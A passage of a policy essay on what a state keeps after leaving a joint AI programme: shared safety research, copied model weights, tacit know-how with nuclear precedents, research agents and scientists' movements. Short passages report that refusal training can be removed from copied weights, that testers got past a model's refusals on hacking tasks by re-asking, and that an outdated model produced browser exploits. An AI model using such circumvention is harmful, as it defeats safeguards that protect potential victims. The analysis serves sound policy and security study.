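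Some researchers have judged two areas easier to share than others. One is *verification*, which means technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Verification usually confirms something the developer already knows, so it rarely makes the model better. The other is writing common protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or a standard procedure for reporting one. These mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form.

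Bucknall and colleagues found cooperation on shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder. Computers and software for safety research can also be used to build more powerful models. Evaluations sometimes need secret information, for example when they test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. Even verification has risks, since inspectors could learn how a data centre is protected. The researchers based these conclusions on their own judgement of each area and did not try to measure the benefits.

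The analysis concerns cooperation between rivals, but much of it also applies when a state leaves a joint programme. Once the other members have shut the departing state out of shared computers, it can no longer tamper with them, although a flaw it planted earlier could remain. The main question is then what the state has learned.

The argument for letting a former member keep safety results is that it will probably go on building or using AI. If its systems fail, or if criminals steal them, the harm could cross borders. Safety methods make such harm less likely, and the other members lose nothing when a former member uses them. Verification methods are also useful after exit, because a former member may later join a treaty that limits AI. It would trust the treaty's checks more readily if its own scientists had helped design them.

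Governments have shared safety technology with rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States also shares data on objects in orbit with China to prevent satellite collisions, according to Dennis and colleagues. The device designs are the closer precedent for safety research that a departing state keeps, because the United States could never have taken them back, whereas it could stop sending new orbital data at any time.

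The main objection is that some safety methods also make models more capable. A well-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful. In its published method, DeepSeek trained one scoring model on 66,000 pairs of answers to reward helpfulness and another on 106,000 labelled examples to reward safety. It used the same training settings for both, so a state that learned to train the safety model could easily train the helpfulness model too.

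Evaluations raise the same problem. Testers look for ways to improve a model's performance so that they can find out how much harm it could do. Simply telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. A test for a dangerous ability could also show a hostile state how close it was to building a model with that ability.

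This objection applies more strongly to some safety results than to others. It hardly affects incident reporting or a method for counting the chips in a data centre. For a training technique, the members would need to consider how much a departing state could gain beyond what others have already published, and whether it would use the technique for safety at all. The programme could publish safety results by default, after a review that held back weapons-related tests and the most effective ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. A departing state that had worked on the withheld tests would still know them, so the review would need to come before the programme shared results with all its members.

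## Copied model weights

A state that leaves with a copy of the finished weights has a working model on the day it exits, as good as the one its former partners are running. If it left with only the training recipe, it would still have to build the model.

The best evidence on the value of copied weights comes from *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of *closed-weight* models keep the weights and give users only hosted access. A state that leaves with a copy of the programme's weights can do whatever anyone can do with a downloaded open-weight model, and it may be the only party outside the programme that has those weights.

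### What a state can do with a copy

A state that keeps a copy of the weights can run the model in private. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was hacked in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines so that none of the attackers' data left them. A defence ministry could use a copied model on secret documents in the same way, without its former partners seeing the questions or answers.

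The state can also train the model further on its own language, laws or military records, which takes far less computing power than training a new one. For reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's, the joint model might be a better starting point than any public model.

Removing a copied model's restrictions is usually easy. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the operator of a hosted model can also filter questions, watch for misuse and ban users. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the operator's measures depend on controlling access, and that anyone with the weights can often reverse the training. In the institute's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

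Finally, the state can train other models on millions of worked answers written by the copied model. Customers of a hosted model can try this too, but the operator may notice and cut them off.

The copy comes without updates, security fixes or successor models. The state may also lack the chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a trillion bytes of memory just to load. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 billion bytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips. Two ordinary servers with eight chips each would hold it with some room for working memory, which is enough for a small team of analysts or hackers. A public service with millions of users would need many times more chips.

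### How long copying takes

The time to copy a model over a network is the model's size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries ten gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can copy this in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower because addressing and error checking use part of the link's capacity.

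Kimi K3, a larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per weight, copying them over the same link would take about 37 minutes.

A state could copy a model discreetly by doing it slowly. Copying the trillion-weight file over the four months' notice that Finke recommends would require less than 0.8 megabits a second, less than a typical video call uses. Guards who watch only for a sudden large transfer would miss it.

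A member that received the weights officially would not need to hide its copies. Its engineers would routinely make backups, and some backup systems copy files automatically, so its government might not know how many copies it had.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

The argument that nobody could check whether a leaver had deleted its weights has five premises:

1. A copy is exact. It works as well as the original, and nothing in the file shows which came first.
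2. Copying leaves the original intact. A state can wipe the declared file and lose nothing.
3. A copy is small and inert. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which needs no power and can lie in a safe for years.
4. The state kept the file on its own machines, so it also controlled the logs that would have recorded any copying.
5. An inspector who finds a copy has proved a breach. An inspector who finds nothing has learned only about the places searched, and nobody can search every safe in a country.

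If all five hold, a state that leaves cannot prove that it has deleted the weights, even when it has. The remaining members will then probably plan as if every departing state had kept them, which gives a departing state less reason to delete them.

A programme can change only premise 4. If the weights had never left sealed machines that the members monitored together, an inventory could account for every copy. Splitting or encrypting the weights serves the same purpose.

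Inspections cannot prove that the leaver kept no copy, but finding nothing can still make a hidden copy less likely. Suppose the other members think there is a 50 per cent chance that the leaver kept one, and that their inspection would find it one time in ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. If the inspection would find a copy nine times in ten, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but for a copy on a memory card it is surely much closer to one in ten.

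Inspectors could visit the departing state's known data centres, which are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and look for the copied model among the programs running there. This would make it risky to offer the model to a whole population, but it would not reveal a stored copy or the two servers that a small team needs. Inspectors would also have to recognise the model after the state had renamed it, encrypted the file or trained it further. They would need the state's permission to examine its computers, and a government that has just left on bad terms may well refuse.

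*Watermarking* means hiding a distinctive pattern in a model. If the programme gave each member a slightly different version of the weights, it could trace a copy found on the internet to the member that had received it. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a watermarked version of an older model. Mistral could not use the watermark to get the model back. Watermarking might discourage a departing state from selling or publishing its copy, but it doesn't help if the state keeps the copy secret. Some watermarks put a statistical pattern in the model's answers, which outsiders can detect only if the state lets them see those answers.

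The other members could also watch for large-scale use of the copy. If a company in the leaver's territory opened a suspiciously good AI service, they could ask it and the joint model the same unusual questions and compare the mistakes. A close match would be strong evidence of copying, although the company might say that it had only trained its own model on the joint model's answers. If an intelligence agency used the copy internally, the other members would have no answers to compare. They would depend on spies or defectors, who would be hard to find because very few people need to know about a copy on a single drive.

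### Leaks, thefts and RAND's security levels

The best-known leaks involved people who had obtained the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating. A leak of Mistral's weights came from a customer.

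In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for some accounts. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, writes that the intruders had access to incomplete model weights. These were customers' unfinished models, so the breach is not evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

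The Fireworks break-in shows how hard it is to establish what has been copied. The company discovered the break-in on 6 October, and its first statement said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林. It corrected this only on 9 November, after an investigation with an outside security firm, even though it controlled its own systems and wanted to know the answer. Inspectors in a hostile country would find the task harder, because they would not control the systems and could not count on help from those who did.

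A second intrusion occurred on 24 October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, explains that the attackers got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. Under Belfield's plan to send weights to a licensed body in each country, each body would have its own suppliers.

The usual framework for protecting weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack a system that holds weights, and judged which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that the defences should stop:

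| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Level 5, the top of the scale, is still mostly a goal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes it only as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. In an essay for the think tank IFP, the people who wrote the framework proposed a national sprint to reach Level 5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for a Level 5 site that runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses *data diodes*, devices that let data travel in only one direction.

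Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that a private company may need government help to prevent determined states from stealing its model weights. She also wants any government-led project to have a plan ready in case its weights are stolen.

The levels describe defences against someone who has to break in, and a member that has been given a copy doesn't have to. They matter more for protecting that copy from theft afterwards. Suppose nine founding members each hold a copy, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is about 17 per cent. When one of the nine leaves, its copy is still at risk, but the others can no longer inspect that state's defences or make it improve them.

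### How fast a copy loses value

A copied model stays as capable as it was, but it gives the state an advantage over outsiders only until they can get something equally good. Two comparisons suggest how long that takes. The first is between American and Chinese models. Finke assumes that American models lead by about seven months. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

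The second comparison, between closed and open-weight models, is more useful here because anyone can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so these figures also give a rough update on the gap between the two countries.

Three other groups examined GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found its general abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different set of tests and matched it with the newer GPT-5.4. Britain's AISI tested only hacking. It used 70 short tasks and simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2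 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, general ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, general ability | About 6 months |
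| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Each gap is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that scores as well. It does not measure how far ahead the best closed model is when the open one is released. On yaroslavvb's index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Gaps in test scores can give a different impression. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, which is hard to convert into months.

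The tests may also overstate how capable open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. If so, a copy of a good closed model would keep its advantage for longer than the table suggests.

How long a departing state keeps its advantage also depends on the age of the model it copied. If open models take *L* months to catch up and the copied model is *a* months old at exit, the state has about *L* − *a* months of advantage left. With Finke's four-month notice period, the programme could stop sending new weights on the day a member gave notice, so the member's newest model would be at least four months old when it left. If *L* is between four and seven months, the state would have at most three months of advantage left.

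This estimate assumes that the programme's models are at the frontier. A partnership without the United States and China, like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose, might build models no better than open ones, and a copy would give a departing state no special advantage. The estimate also assumes that companies will keep publishing strong models. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of 2026. If they stopped publishing, a copied model could stay exclusive for much longer.

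A copied model can still be useful after it has lost its advantage. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A ministry could keep using a copied model for such work for years, though by then it could also download a free one.

### Why an outdated copy can still do harm

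A copied model may still be able to do harm after better models have made it uncompetitive, because the harm it can do depends on the defences it meets, and these may improve slowly.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, which was then six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases and produced working attacks that cost about $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim.

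Old models can also be cheap to run, which lets an attacker try many times. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

A copied model should become less useful for hacking over time, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair software flaws. However, hospitals and factories often run software that nobody has updated for years. Biology is more worrying, because a model that could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen would do so equally well ten years later, and vaccines and disease monitoring improve more slowly than software.

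Once public models are as capable as the joint model, one more copy in a former member's hands probably adds little danger for most abilities. The exception is when the joint model can do something that public models can't, for instance because the members trained it on classified data or kept it secret because it was dangerous. The copy could then remain a special risk long after other models had overtaken it in everything else.

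The remaining members would face a further danger if they kept using the same model. With the weights, the departing state's engineers can privately test millions of inputs to look for ones that make the model give wrong answers or ignore its instructions. Some of these inputs might also work on later models that the programme built from the same weights. The members could stop using the model for sensitive work when a state leaves, but they would need a replacement ready that the departing state had never had a copy of.

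## Know-how that is learned by practice

Besides any files it has kept, a state that leaves takes home engineers who have spent years training models beside colleagues from other countries. Much of what they learned is *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn by practice or beside experts and have not fully written down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher and who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

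Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter when a state leaves a programme, because an engineer can write down a merely unwritten skill before going home, but a skill that nobody can put into words leaves only with the people who have it.

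### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how a new kind of gas laser spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the laser in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

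Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, and some of those sources were internal. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken in somebody who had worked there. A Canadian scientist told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Much of what the articles left out was not secret. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a wire that connects a large capacitor to the laser's upper electrode. If the wire is too long, its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stops the laser from working. A circuit diagram shows the connection but not the wire's length. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which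 made the wire too long, while those who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor up beside the electrode.

The opposite mistake was to take too much care. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory could not machine the electrodes, and Collins thinks it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

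Scientists who visited a laboratory to learn how to build a laser often failed when they tried it at home, and had to telephone or go back. This was partly because the people who had built the first lasers did not fully understand them either. A state that has left a joint programme can't go back to its former partners for help. Its engineers keep what they had learned by the day it left, and may not find out what they missed until something fails.

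Members can also hold back know-how without breaking any rule about sharing. Many of the scientists Collins interviewed answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member that expected a partner to leave could do the same for months beforehand, and the partner would have trouble proving it.

The study covers a few laboratories and one cheap device, and it includes evidence that people can overcome these obstacles. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser. Written instructions also improved. One later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although the American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned to check the measurements.

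Other skills have taken much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat them, and Collins attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Whether the world could forget how to make a bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that states could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons. Designers depend on judgement that no document fully records, and they pass it on by working with younger designers. If design work stopped everywhere and nobody trained a new generation, that judgement would be lost when the existing designers died. A government that later wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it.

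They drew on the historical record and on designers' recollections. In a summary for The Independent, they recall that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, expected obtaining plutonium and enriched uranium to be the difficult part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, told Edward Teller that it was not worth joining Los Alamos, the new weapons laboratory, because the bomb would be simple to design. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

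An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a credible design, but they never had to cast plutonium or make the explosives fire together, the tasks that depend most on hands-on skill. They also had help that a real newcomer would lack, because experienced staff worked out what the results of their proposed experiments would have been.

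MacKenzie and Spinardi rightly call uninvention "qualified", since anyone reinventing the bomb would know from the start that it works. Their argument applies in a weaker form to a state that leaves the programme. If its engineers continue to train large models, they will not forget how. If they return to a country without a large cluster, they will have nothing to practise on, and their experience will become outdated as the remaining members replace the machines and methods they know.

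### Britain after the McMahon Act

The British atomic bomb is the closest historical case to a state leaving a joint research programme, although Britain did not choose to leave. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain worked on the bomb together. About two dozen scientists from the British side went to Los Alamos, and others worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, then barred American officials from sharing such information with any foreign country, and Britain could neither vote on it nor appeal.

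The British scientists had worked on the central problem. Rudolf Peierls led a group on the theory of *implosion*, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Klaus Fuchs worked on the same calculations, James Tuck on the shaped explosives, Ernest Titterton on the electronics that set them off, and William Penney on the effects of the blast. Together they were able to write a working description of the plutonium bomb, and did so.

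They also knew to avoid a simpler plutonium weapon that would have fired one piece of the metal into another. Los Alamos had spent more than a year on it before measurements in 1944 showed that it would go off too early and fizzle, so Britain could skip that work.

The largest gap was in making the plutonium. No British scientist had worked at Hanford, where the American production reactors stood, because wartime rules limited which sites they could join. Margaret Gowing's official history, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), describes the work that remained. British engineers first planned water-cooled reactors like Hanford's, but chose air cooling because they worried about what would happen if the water failed. Chemists, starting with about 20 milligrams of plutonium, had to work out how to extract it from spent fuel. Others had to learn to cast the metal.

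Some lessons came only from running the plant. In 1952 the graphite in the new reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, unexpectedly heated up as it released energy that radiation had stored in it. Operators then began to release the energy deliberately and periodically. In October 1957 one of these operations ended in a fire that spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside.

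| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1946 | President Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| January 1947 | British ministers secretly decide to build a bomb |
| October 1950 | The first Windscale reactor starts up |
| Early 1952 | Windscale produces its first plutonium metal |
| 3 October 1952 | Britain tests a bomb off the coast of Australia |

Britain took five years and nine months to get from the decision to the test. The Manhattan Project took just under three years, with far more money and people. Britain spent much of that time building reactors and waiting for plutonium, so the interval does not measure how long it took to recover missing know-how.

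British experience looks even less valuable when compared with the Soviet programme. The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945 and produced a test four years later. It had no scientists working openly at Los Alamos, but it had stolen documents, some from its spy Fuchs. It also spent much more than Britain could afford. The knowledge that British veterans brought home gave their country a reliable design and spared it some dead ends, but Britain still needed factories.

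The know-how Britain retained may have helped it more by giving others a reason to cooperate again. After British hydrogen bomb tests in 1957 and 1958, the United States changed its law and signed a new agreement on nuclear weapons with Britain. If a former member can show that it would develop the technology anyway, its old partners have less to protect by excluding it.

### Basic centrifuges and complex safety devices

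Tacit knowledge is not always decisive. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp (2014) looked at the history of uranium centrifuge work in twenty countries and found that most had built basic machines without much outside help, often with small teams and ordinary workshop tools. He concludes that export controls on parts cannot stop a determined state for long.

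Outside help did not guarantee success either. Libya bought centrifuges, parts and designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up its programme in 2003 before it had enriched any uranium.

Kemp's finding is about simple centrifuges, and it includes both published knowledge and memory. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian held by the Soviet Union after the war, rebuilt a Soviet centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. His report was public, so later teams could start from it. They still had to learn to balance the rotors and keep the bearings from failing, but they could learn this by testing machines on a bench, breaking one after another until one ran.

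A team can work out an unwritten skill for itself if each attempt is cheap and failure shows up quickly, which probably explains much of the difference between the cases. British engineers could not learn about Windscale's graphite that way, because they needed a full-sized reactor and months of operation.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a conclusion closer to Collins's in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of American decisions on whether to help other nuclear powers make their weapons safer from accident and theft. Unlike the simple locking devices that the United States had described to the Soviet Union, more complex safety technology depended on tacit knowledge. Ding found that governments could pass on this knowledge only through close technical cooperation, with specialists from both sides working together over time.

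In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear safety and security that was eager to learn, and the United States as pre-eminent in both. The two countries' weapons laboratories held exchanges during the 1990s, but these stopped at the end of the decade after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing weapons designs.

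Ding's finding complicates the idea that a programme can safely let a former member keep its safety research. Published papers may be enough to teach simple methods, but teaching complex ones would require continued meetings with the former member's engineers, where the remaining members might also reveal how their most capable systems work.

### The unwritten part of frontier AI

Training a frontier model requires at least two skills that papers describe poorly. One is working out why a training run is failing. The model's errors may suddenly increase in the fifth week, and the cause might be a faulty chip, a bad batch of text, a rounding problem or a setting that was slightly too high from the start. Engineers who have seen many such failures know what to check first and when a run will recover if left alone.

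In 2022, Meta published the logbook of OPT, a model with 175 billion weights, giving outsiders a rare view of this work. Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the model's errors grew out of control, the engineers went back to an earlier saved version and changed the settings, often without being sure what had gone wrong.

The other skill is judging which techniques that work in small experiments will also work at large scale. Small tests can mislead, as those of sparse attention seem to have done, and papers leave out many of the techniques that failed at large scale.

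Both skills are more like running Windscale than balancing a centrifuge. A small laboratory can practise on small models every day, but many failures appear only on thousands of chips, and each attempt at that scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A member whose engineers had worked on the programme's large runs would take home experience that it could not cheaply buy or repeat. A member whose engineers had only sent data and read the results would be closer to Britain's position on plutonium production.

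Know-how in AI work is easier to record than know-how in a laser laboratory because most of the setup is software. The equivalent of the wire's length is a line in a settings file, and anyone who copies the whole directory gets it, even if nobody noticed that it mattered. The copy leaves out how the particular cluster behaves and why the engineers chose those settings.

### What research agents change

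AI agents now do part of this skilled work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published in November, estimates how well coding agents do on its own researchers' tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | October 2026 | 46%, up from 23% in March |
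| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | October 2026 | 35%, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | August to October 2026 | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the rise since March does not isolate an improvement in the agents.

The monitoring figure is the most relevant here because it covers part of what experienced engineers used to do. However, the estimate does not separate noticing a problem from deciding what to do about it, which is harder. In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI offers evidence that agents also help with diagnosis. Several of its teams held regular sessions where colleagues could bring experiments that were not working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding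 the sessions. Fewer people also asked for help in one of the main internal support channels.

Agents had taken over much less of the judgement about what to try. The September report found that little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and that people still judged which ideas and results to pursue. Share of text is a crude measure, since a good decision about an experiment may take one sentence and the code for it thousands of lines. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range also needed a person to step in at least once. On this evidence, agents are acquiring know-how about running experiments faster than know-how about choosing them.

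The effect on research may already be large. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. It judged that AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing, but its reasons are withheld from the public version of its report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates from METR's findings that AI may be making the company's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and it rests on a simple model of how labour and computing combine.

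AI agents make a joint programme's know-how easier to copy, because an agent that repairs a training run leaves a log of the commands it tried, the results and the change that worked. Engineers have never kept such detailed records, and a few years of logs from a large programme would include thousands of failures and repairs. A departing state that had copied these logs could have its own agents search them when a run went wrong, or train a model on them.

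People might learn from the logs too. Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge* suggests that novices could gain expertise faster by studying a large library of examples with their context, but presents this as a hypothesis with indirect evidence. The logs would have gaps, because an agent may record a successful repair without having found the real cause.

Know-how also becomes easier to withhold when it is held in AI agents rather than engineers' heads, because the other members can cut off agents that run on the programme's computers and keep their logs. A departing state might bring all its scientists home and find that they work far more slowly without the agents. EconoTimes reports that when OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their frontier coding agents, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff.

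Public agents would make up for some of this lost know-how. If open-weight models stay only several months behind the programme's models, a former member could soon run agents with similar general skill in programming and diagnosing faults. These agents would lack information about the programme's own software, cluster and past failures unless the state had copied the logs.

Scientists who hand their troubleshooting to agents also get less practice at it. The sessions that emptied at OpenAI had let engineers watch each other solve problems, which is how the laser builders learned. A member that wants to keep this skill after exit would need its own people to keep diagnosing some failures, even when an agent could do it sooner. This would slow the programme's research, and the other members might reasonably ask why the state was preparing to manage without them.

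## Scientists trained at joint laboratories

The people who work on a programme hold most of its know-how. When a state withdraws, neither its government nor the remaining members can decide where a scientist lives. How much the state keeps therefore depends partly on scientists' private decisions about careers, salaries and families.

| What happens to the scientist | Who decides | What the programme can lawfully do |
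|---|---|---|
| Goes home | The scientist | Offer a better job |
| Stays with the programme | The scientist, and the host state, which controls residence | Keep the post open and press the host state for a permit |
| Moves to a third country | The scientist, a new employer and that country's immigration service | Very little, apart from enforcing secrecy duties |
| Gets an order to return | The home government, if it is still the employer | Employ the scientist directly from the start |
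| Cannot leave the home country | The home government | Almost nothing |

The programme has most influence over the terms of employment. A scientist on secondment still works for a ministry or university at home, which can end the posting. A scientist employed directly by the programme would have to resign to obey a recall, but the home government could still pressure them through their pension, passport or relatives.

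Neither the programme nor the host state can simply stop scientists from going home. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and forbids governments from arbitrarily barring people from entering their own. A government may restrict departures by law when national security requires it, but it would have trouble justifying a rule that stopped all scientists from one country from leaving.

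### From Dubna to the Chinese bomb

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) opened in 1956 at Dubna, north of Moscow, on the site of a secret Soviet laboratory. It was the socialist states' counterpart to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. China was a founding member and one of the largest contributors. Its scientists' work there depended heavily on relations between Beijing and Moscow, as Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov explain in *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)* (2021).

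Wang Ganchang, who had studied in Berlin under the physicist Lise Meitner, led the Chinese group and became a vice-director of the institute. His team searched more than 40,000 photographs of particle tracks and discovered the anti-sigma-minus hyperon, a short-lived antiparticle.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised China help with a nuclear bomb, but the split between the two governments ended this in the late 1950s, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Moscow recalled its advisers from China in 1960. Wang returned to Beijing at the end of that year and joined the bomb programme, as JINR's *Dedicated to Wang Ganchang’s birthday* recounts. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. According to JINR's newspaper, Wang was among the key developers of Chinese nuclear weapons until the mid-1970s.

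A younger theorist, Zhou Guangzhao, returned to China from Dubna in 1961. By Chinese accounts, the designers of China's atomic bomb had repeated one calculation nine times and kept getting a result that conflicted with a Soviet adviser's figure. Zhou used a separate physical argument to show that the Soviet figure could not be right, and the designers were able to continue with their own.

Dubna's contribution to the Chinese weapons project is hard to isolate. Wang was already an accomplished experimenter when he arrived, and other leaders of the project had trained in Britain or the United States. The institute did open research on particles and didn't teach anyone to build a weapon, but it gave its Chinese staff several years on advanced equipment and experience of running large experiments. The case suggests that researchers who work only on the open projects of a joint AI programme may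 still become useful to a secret project at home.

Wang and Zhou also went home while China was still a member of the institute. China did not leave until 1965, after its first test, so a rule that applied only on exit would have come too late. Their training also stayed valuable for longer than a copied model would, because Wang later supervised younger physicists and headed China's main atomic energy institute from 1978.

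### The French scientists from Montreal

During the Second World War, Britain and Canada ran a nuclear laboratory in Montreal that cooperated uneasily with the Manhattan Project. Five of its scientists had come from France: Hans Halban, Lew Kowarski, Pierre Auger, Bertrand Goldschmidt and Jules Guéron. American officials distrusted them and considered interning them, partly because they feared France would become a rival. France was not a member of the project, so these men had joined as individuals.

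Goldschmidt had worked on plutonium with the American chemist Glenn Seaborg and brought a few micrograms of it to Canada, along with what he had learned. He developed his own process for extracting plutonium there. Kowarski designed ZEEP, the first reactor to run outside the United States, which started up on 5 September 1945.

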